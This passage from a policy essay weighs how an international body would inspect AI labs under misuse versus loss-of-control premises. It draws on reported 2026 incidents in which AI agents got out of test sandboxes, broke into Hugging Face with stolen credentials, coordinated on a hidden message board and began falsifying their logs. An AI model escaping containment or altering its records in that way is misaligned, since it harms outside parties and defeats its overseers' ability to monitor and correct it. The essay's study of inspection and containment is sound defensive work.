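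OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from the removals it noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and editing. A body with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this because it would not need an invitation.

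Even with full access, three people could not have read the material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no lies from the model but was not confident that it would have detected them. An inspecting body would be wise to use models from several developers and compare their conclusions.

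METR had described a more thorough inquiry in July. The Decoder reports that it would trace the misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

### Embedded evaluators

An inquiry that begins after an attack cannot prevent it. On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed that developers accept *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who have continuing access and work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to accepting them regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

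By December both companies had taken first steps. Anthropic had let in METR staff, and OpenAI had made agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's visit to OpenAI, by six people over four months, amounts to roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for METR's inquiry in the summer.

An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in May could have learned what the internal team saw and still been there when the alert came on June 27. Connecting the two would have required only access to both reports and someone in authority who was obliged to listen. The access agreements should therefore cover alerts and incident records as well as models, and specify whom evaluators may tell if the company does nothing.

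Both companies chose their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may soften their criticism, as METR's account of its own drafting suggests, and those who spend months in its office can come to share the company's assumptions. An international body could reduce both problems by approving and paying the evaluators, moving them between companies and receiving reports of serious incidents directly from them. It would still have to prevent companies from hiding projects from the evaluators, which is again the problem of undeclared models and chips.

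### Common rules for containment and reporting

In an open letter of October 13, 400 scientists called for an international body to deal with containment standards and incident reporting, the two practices that had failed most visibly over the summer. A containment standard could, for example, forbid sandboxes from sharing logins and require testers to try every route to the internet before a test begins.

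The summer's events are good evidence for shared reporting, although the reporting was voluntary and its success was partly luck. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognize its own agents' work, because the two companies compared notes and found the same stolen credentials. After OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, Anthropic found in two days what had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic warned Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models.

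If a reporting rule covered only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would have had little to report before July. If it covered any unauthorized internet access by an agent, OpenAI would have had to start reporting in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. This lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports, but an international body could sort them and warn other developers that used the same software.

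Companies may fear that reporting an incident will help hackers or lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. The body could tell governments that an incident had occurred but keep the technical details confidential until the developer had fixed the fault. It could also punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. Inspectors would check the reports against the developer's alert records, since a company that reported nothing all year might have excellent isolation or poor monitoring.

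### Research and researchers

Better isolation and monitoring make a laboratory safer without changing what it is trying to build. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would go further by restricting research that advances AI toward superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training a model across many small sites. Article IX covers how to check that researchers comply.

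The draft restricts research mainly so that better training methods do not undermine its limits on chips. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training job that needs *N* chips today will, after *t* years, need only

*N* ÷ 3^*t* chips.

A job that needs 10,000 chips would thus need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. In little more than four years, the hidden cluster that inspectors had to find would shrink from the size of a large industrial building to a few server racks. By the MIRI paper's ratings, it would go from probably easy to find to quite difficult. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the job would still need about 3,500 chips after four years.

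The calculation assumes that progress would otherwise continue at the same speed, which is doubtful. Researchers often test new methods by training models, so a limit on large training runs would itself slow research. But some improvements come from small experiments, and anyone could use a published method on hidden chips. The argument therefore supports some control of research, though perhaps less than a steady threefold improvement would justify.

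Inspectors would have to keep track of researchers because they cannot count ideas. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors embedded in selected organizations. Leading companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff. A dozen pairs of interviewers could see all of them annually if each pair interviewed two people a day for 220 days a year. Inspectors could use employment records to decide whom to interview first. For example, if 40 specialists in training methods left their companies within a few months and none appeared to have a new employer, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone.

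As in the search for hidden data centers, interviews would work best where people feel free to talk. A state running a secret program could also train new researchers who were not on any list.

An auditor under Article IX would ask what problem a team was trying to solve, and the project could end if that research was forbidden. The embedded evaluators now working in OpenAI and Anthropic examine whether models and safeguards are sound. Companies that have welcomed these evaluators may well resist the auditors.

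Scientists would have reason to resist as well. A faster way to train a model that reads X-rays might also speed up the training of a general one, so a ban could reach far beyond the laboratories it was meant for. Researchers might avoid permitted subjects because they could not tell what was forbidden. A government could also abuse a system that tracks where scientists work, for example by accusing a critic of forbidden research or by questioning a foreign company's staff to learn its secrets.

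Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions target only research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. They concede that bans are usually not the best response to a dangerous technology, and that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule and risk leaking sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the present course carries greater risks, including of authoritarian rule, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify measures that would otherwise go too far.

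Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely has little reason to accept that bargain. Scher and colleagues also expect that the restrictions may eventually have to expand, so the claim that they are narrow needs qualifying. Independent courts, published definitions of forbidden work and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of abuse, but they would not protect a scientist whose government ignored its courts.

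Interviews also depend on people knowing what research their laboratory has done. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research, but agents already run long experiments with little supervision. If agents discovered a better training method, the first record might be in their logs, and the agents at OpenAI had begun learning to falsify theirs.

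## How the premise changes what is inspected

An international body would never have enough inspectors for every data center, developer, contractor and university that works on AI, so it would have to choose among them. A sensible choice depends on how its founders expect the harm to begin.

### The argument in steps

The argument for letting the premise guide that choice has four steps:

1. Inspectors should look where the harm can start.
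2. On the misuse premise, the harm starts with an actor's purpose.
3. On the loss-of-control premise, it can start in a lawful laboratory that follows its declared plan.
4. A body that accepts the loss-of-control premise therefore has to inspect things that a body concerned only with misuse can leave alone.

Looking where harm starts leaves time for a response. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, observes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they have information but no warning. Sometimes, though, a bottleneck is a better place to check than the starting point. Customs officers search for drugs at ports because there are far fewer ports than fields. AI chips are a similar bottleneck, since anyone who trains a leading model needs thousands of them, whatever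 the model is for.

The step about purpose matches how many existing treaties work. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes among measures that block access to a technology during its development, measures that ban or limit possession of a weapon, and measures that regulate its use. The land mine ban, for example, forbids producing and stockpiling the mines but does not restrict the underlying technology. Rules against misuse can work like this because the same model may be harmless with one user and dangerous with another. Inspectors then monitor the people who buy the chips, rent the computing time or send the requests.

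Preventing loss of control also requires rules on development, because it can happen before anyone outside the laboratory has used the model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the design of AI systems may soon shape world order as much as their users' choices do. Scher and colleagues make a similar point by comparing their draft treaty with the international ban on blinding laser weapons. The laser ban does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one accidentally, whereas their treaty has to prevent people from creating superintelligence by accident. An inspector therefore could not rule out that danger by proving that nobody at a company wanted to create superintelligence.

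The last step is slightly overstated, because a misuse inspector also has to test models to find out how much they would help an attacker. The loss-of-control premise mainly adds training methods, test networks, internal monitoring and staff decisions to the inspection. It also makes some checks less important. If the worry is that a model will do something nobody asked for, the customer's nationality matters much less than the tools and accounts the customer gives the model.

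### What each inspector asks

| Object | Misuse premise | Loss-of-control premise |
|---|---|---|
| **Facilities** | | |
| Declared data center | Who is using the chips, and for what? | Could a model get out of here, and would anyone notice? |
| Hidden cluster | What does its owner plan to do with it? | Is anyone training or running a model here without outside checks? |
| Weights vault | Can a thief get in? | Can the model get out? |
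| **Organizations** | | |
| Developer | Does it turn away prohibited actors? | Who can stop a run, and do they hear about warnings? |
| Cloud provider | Who owns and pays for this account? | Can a customer train a powerful model here without review? |
| Testing contractor | Who has access to the unreleased model? | Is the test network really closed? |
| University | Is anyone working for a prohibited actor? | Could its research make dangerous training much cheaper? |
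| **Artifacts** | | |
| Chip | Has anyone diverted it? | Is it part of a run that nobody has reviewed? |
| Training code and data | Is someone preparing the model for a prohibited use? | Does the training reward cheating or concealment? |
| Model | How much does it help someone who wants to do harm? | What does it do that nobody asked for? |
| Log | Which user gave the instruction? | What did the agent do, and could it have altered the record? |

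Most of the misuse questions are about people, and inspectors can answer many of them from contracts, shipping papers and account records. Inspectors would need more than records for most of the loss-of-control questions, which are about what a system might do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable way to detect the harm an AI system may cause before it happens. Some researchers try to interpret a model's internal calculations, but their methods are not yet mature enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive. A body founded on the loss-of-control premise would therefore have more to inspect and be less certain of its findings.

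### Five cases

A company might have 50,000 H100s in one building, with every chip on the register, genuine customers, and every training run reported. Baker and colleagues identify two ways its declarations could still fail. They could be false, or true but describe something the rules forbid, such as training on prohibited biological sequences. A misuse inspector who has ruled out both can clear the site.

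The loss-of-control inspector also has to consider that a company's declarations may be honest and break no rule, yet describe a model the company cannot contain. The inspector can act on this only if the rules require containment, because suspecting a lawful company of carelessness is not grounds to refuse clearance. Founders who accept the loss-of-control premise must therefore write that requirement into the rules.

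An intelligence agency's cluster is harder to inspect, and the MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors lighter access there than at a commercial site. An inspector looking for misuse wants to know what the agency uses the chips for, which the agency wants to hide. An inspector concerned with loss of control may need less access, because they can start with less sensitive questions. For example, if the agency uses an existing model to translate documents on a network with no outside connection, inspectors can check the network without reading the documents.

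This advantage disappears if the agency runs hacking agents. The agents must reach foreign networks to be useful, so the agency cannot confine them to a closed network. Their limits may be a list of approved targets, which the agency will guard closely. A program could compare the agents' actions with the list and report only "yes" or "no", the smallest result that Baker and colleagues consider for a compliance test. Even then, foreign inspectors would learn that the agency has such agents.

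The third case is a university group with eight H100s, worth about $250,000, that discovers a much more efficient way to train models. A misuse inspector would find no prohibited person or purpose. The group also has only half the chips that the MIRI draft lets people keep outside monitored facilities.

Such a group could still be important. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of the innovations using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. By the formula used earlier for diverted chips, eight H100s could do that much work in about 35 hours. That total is also a tenth of the amount at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters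 of this size.

The group might have found a forbidden method by accident. Article IX of the MIRI draft covers this case by requiring each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". Scher also suggests that researchers in sensitive fields register their plans and submit results for review before publishing them. He thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, which makes it better suited to a well-meaning university than to a secret program. It would be hard to run because researchers often cannot predict where their work will lead.

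Inspectors may be able to leave most university laboratories alone. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone eventually has to test the new method on a larger cluster. If inspectors already review the code for training on monitored clusters, they can look for unfamiliar methods there. This would not catch a state that used the published method in a hidden data center.

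The university case supports the argument less than it first appears to, because cheaper training also helps terrorists and hostile states. Any body that relies on limiting chips therefore has reason to worry about cheaper training under either premise. The loss-of-control premise makes the worry more urgent, because even a careful and lawful user of the method could cause the harm.

The difference is much clearer at a testing contractor. Its staff are authorized, its client is lawful, and its purpose is to make models safer, so a misuse inspector would have little to check beyond who can copy the unreleased model. Yet an open connection in one contractor's test environment let models from three developers reach real companies. If the contractor owns too few chips to appear in any register, inspectors would have to find it through the developers' contracts.

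This case also suggests that a good purpose alone should not justify an exemption. If the concern is loss of control, anyone requesting the MIRI draft's exception for safety evaluations should first have to explain how the evaluators will contain the model. A test designed to bring out a model's most dangerous behavior may need stricter isolation than the product the company sells.

The last case is the vault, the group of machines where a developer stores its model's weights. An inspector worried about theft and one worried about the model escaping would both welcome a slow outgoing connection and an alarm on large transfers. Both would check that everyone on the access list is authorized, but the second would also want to know which AI agents can use those people's accounts, because an agent that helps engineers may have a valid login to the vault.

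A model also has to be running before it can do anything. The stored weights are only a file, so the second inspector would spend more time at the machines that run the model. A model can also cause harm outside those machines without taking its weights with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent commands over the internet while their weights stayed on the developer's machines, so even perfect protection against weight theft would not have stopped them.

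Baker and colleagues describe a possible safeguard that would serve both inspectors. If AI chips had strong enough security features, developers could encrypt every copy of the weights so that only chips with those features could decrypt it. A thief could not run a stolen copy on ordinary chips, and a model that copied itself to an outside machine could not run there either. The safeguard would not stop a model from doing damage through its network connection.

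### Does the distinction matter?

Someone setting up the inspecting body may reasonably doubt that the premise matters much. Baker and colleagues write that, whatever the exact rules, "much of the verification problem is the same" because inspectors have to identify the models, data and code a developer used in order to test them. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Even the MIRI draft, written mainly out of concern about loss of control, begins with a register of chips. If inspectors would visit the same buildings with the same equipment whether they were checking for misuse or loss of control, governments could set up the body without first agreeing on which they fear.

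That would be a political advantage. Scher and colleagues themselves say that people who do not worry about misaligned AI may support a halt because it would also reduce misuse and the risk of mass unemployment.

Inspectors who share instruments can still apply different standards for clearing a site. At an airport, a customs officer and a security officer may look at the same X-ray of a suitcase, but the first lets it through if it contains no undeclared cigarettes and the second if it contains no explosives. Baker and colleagues say that the equipment for running tests need not depend on the rules, but that the content of the tests does. Two inspectors could load the same checkpoint onto the same secure computer, one to test it for misuse and the other for unrequested actions, and the model could pass either test and fail the other.

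Baker and colleagues also apply the claim that the problem is much the same only to rules on models, data and code, and to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They say their methods do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, though whistleblowers could reveal some failures. The university's eight chips fall outside that scope, and so do many of the practices that failed in July, such as shared logins and the handling of alarms. The two premises therefore look most alike when one compares only the objects they share.

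Some instruments are also more useful under one premise than the other. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company should regularly sign a statement that it is doing no forbidden research. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It would do little to expose a state determined to lie. It could be more useful in a law-abiding company, where an employee asked to sign might find out what another team was doing. But even honest employees can report only what they know, and OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July that agents had been using a message board since May.

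The MIRI draft starts with chips largely because inspectors can find and count them, but it also whitelists training methods, restricts research and places auditors in selected organizations. A treaty against misuse could leave out many of these measures and spend the money on customer checks.

The objection is right about a new body's first year or two. Whatever its founders feared, the body would need a register, trained inspectors and some way to search for hidden clusters. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, and they would be just as serious for a treaty against misuse. Governments that disagreed about the premise could therefore start work on all three together.

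The objection is also fairly strong if the treaty simply bans large training runs. An inspector then only has to establish that no such run took place, and neither the company's purpose nor its safety precautions matter. Baker and colleagues show how much a rule this blunt can simplify verification. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a country may own, inspectors would have to search for undeclared clusters but would not need to know what the declared chips were doing.

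The premise matters much more if companies are allowed to keep building advanced models under certain conditions. Inspectors must then decide whether a particular laboratory's model meets those conditions. If the conditions concern only customers and uses, a careless laboratory can meet them.

### What inspection exposes

Looking further into a laboratory exposes more of its secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring which chips a company owns is much less sensitive than declaring how it uses them. A declaration of ownership reveals the location and size of data centers. A rival could use this to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A declaration of use contains the training methods and the weights, which are an AI company's most valuable assets.

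Misuse inspections more often expose customers' secrets, since inspectors may have to read the private requests of many customers to learn whether someone is planning an attack. Loss-of-control inspections expose more about the developer and its staff, because inspectors want to see how engineers train the model and what they did when an alarm went off.

Daley explains why governments find it hard to decide how much to expose to inspectors. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit, but each visit was also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations. The two sides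 did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

He expects a similar dispute over AI to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves them less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better technology may not help, because software that can spot a forbidden run in the records can also extract other secrets from them. For example, records of when chips are out of service may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what a rival could learn from the same records in ten years with better AI.

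Some technologies are easier to inspect without exposing secrets. Daley draws on research that compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed in place and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data center is as visible as a silo but can serve as many purposes as a fermenter. The misuse inspector has to find out what it is being used for. The loss-of-control inspector also has to examine the process in more depth, because a model trained for a harmless purpose may still be dangerous.

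Daley's main remedy is what he calls *filterability*. Inspectors should receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected party should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Checking whether any customer is on a prohibited list is fairly easy to filter, because a program can compare two lists and report "yes" or "no". Judging whether a safety case is sound is much harder to filter, because experts have to read the evidence and argue about it. Daley says nobody has shown that filtering would work for large-scale computing against a capable state.

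Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors increase their access only when a result is unclear. They could first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site more closely, and then allow tests to return more than "yes" or "no". If people had to look at the material, the company's own employees could go first, and inspectors would read the code themselves only as a last resort. Each step risks revealing confidential information, since even a few thousand characters of output could give away part of a training method.

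Scher would have an AI system review the code and pass on only signs of forbidden research. Inspectors would have to make sure that the developer ran the reviewer every time and that nobody could fool it. If they accept the loss-of-control premise, they would also have to consider whether the reviewer itself might sabotage the check. Scher also notes that if AI systems come to do most AI research, monitoring them closely will raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

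### Which premise could justify the cost

The misuse premise gives rival states only a limited reason to open their laboratories. Both want to keep AI-made weapons away from terrorists, but each can do much of that by checking its own suppliers and customers. When each fears misuse by the other's government, each wants to inspect the other's facilities without showing its own. A state that plans to misuse AI has nothing to gain from an honest inspection. The premise can probably justify chip registers, customer checks and some advance notice of large training runs, but it is much less likely to persuade a government to show a rival its training code.

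The loss-of-control premise gives states a stronger reason to accept inspection, because an escaped model could harm the country that built it as well as others. Baker and colleagues note that a state that takes precautions alone may still face the same danger from other states' systems after weakening its own industry. Each state therefore has a reason to accept inspection at home in exchange for inspection abroad. A state can also benefit when inspectors find a fault in one of its own laboratories, since the fault might have harmed its people first.

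The premise also affects how much a technological lead is worth. Daley thinks two states might accept limited monitoring if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If a large lead would bring lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. But a country that expects to lose control of its most advanced system gains much less by building it first.

Whether the gain in safety is worth the exposure depends on the numbers a government believes. Suppose inspection reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by *r*, the disaster would cost a country *D*, and the exposed secrets are worth *S* a year. On cost alone, the country should accept inspection if

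*r* × *D* > *S*.

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion and inspection reduced its annual chance by one in 1,000, inspection would be worth $10 billion a year. If it reduced the chance by only one in 100,000, it would be worth $100 million a year, which is probably less than the value of a leading laboratory's secrets. A government that expects human extinction will put the cost of the disaster far higher and accept almost any exposure of those secrets, but one that regards the break-ins of 2026 as ordinary engineering failures will not.

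The loss-of-control premise can therefore justify more exposure than the misuse premise, but only between governments that both believe it. The public record of late 2026 does not show that the United States and China both believe it. The premise also makes Daley's cycle of doubt and access harder to stop. No test can prove that a model will always stay under control, so opponents of an agreement can always say the inspectors have not seen enough.

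It may be better to begin with the loss-of-control checks that expose the least information. Inspectors can find out whether a test machine can reach the internet, or whether a stop command works in time, without seeing the weights or the training method. They could try both and report only the results. They should avoid taking away a plan of the network, which would help a rival break in. These checks would not show that the model itself was safe, but several of the failures in July were of the kind they test for.

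Governments could test how much such checks expose before they sign anything. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. He thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. The United States and China could each build a mock laboratory, plant faults and invented secrets in it, and let a team of outsiders try the proposed inspection. They could then compare how many faults the team found with how many secrets it learned.
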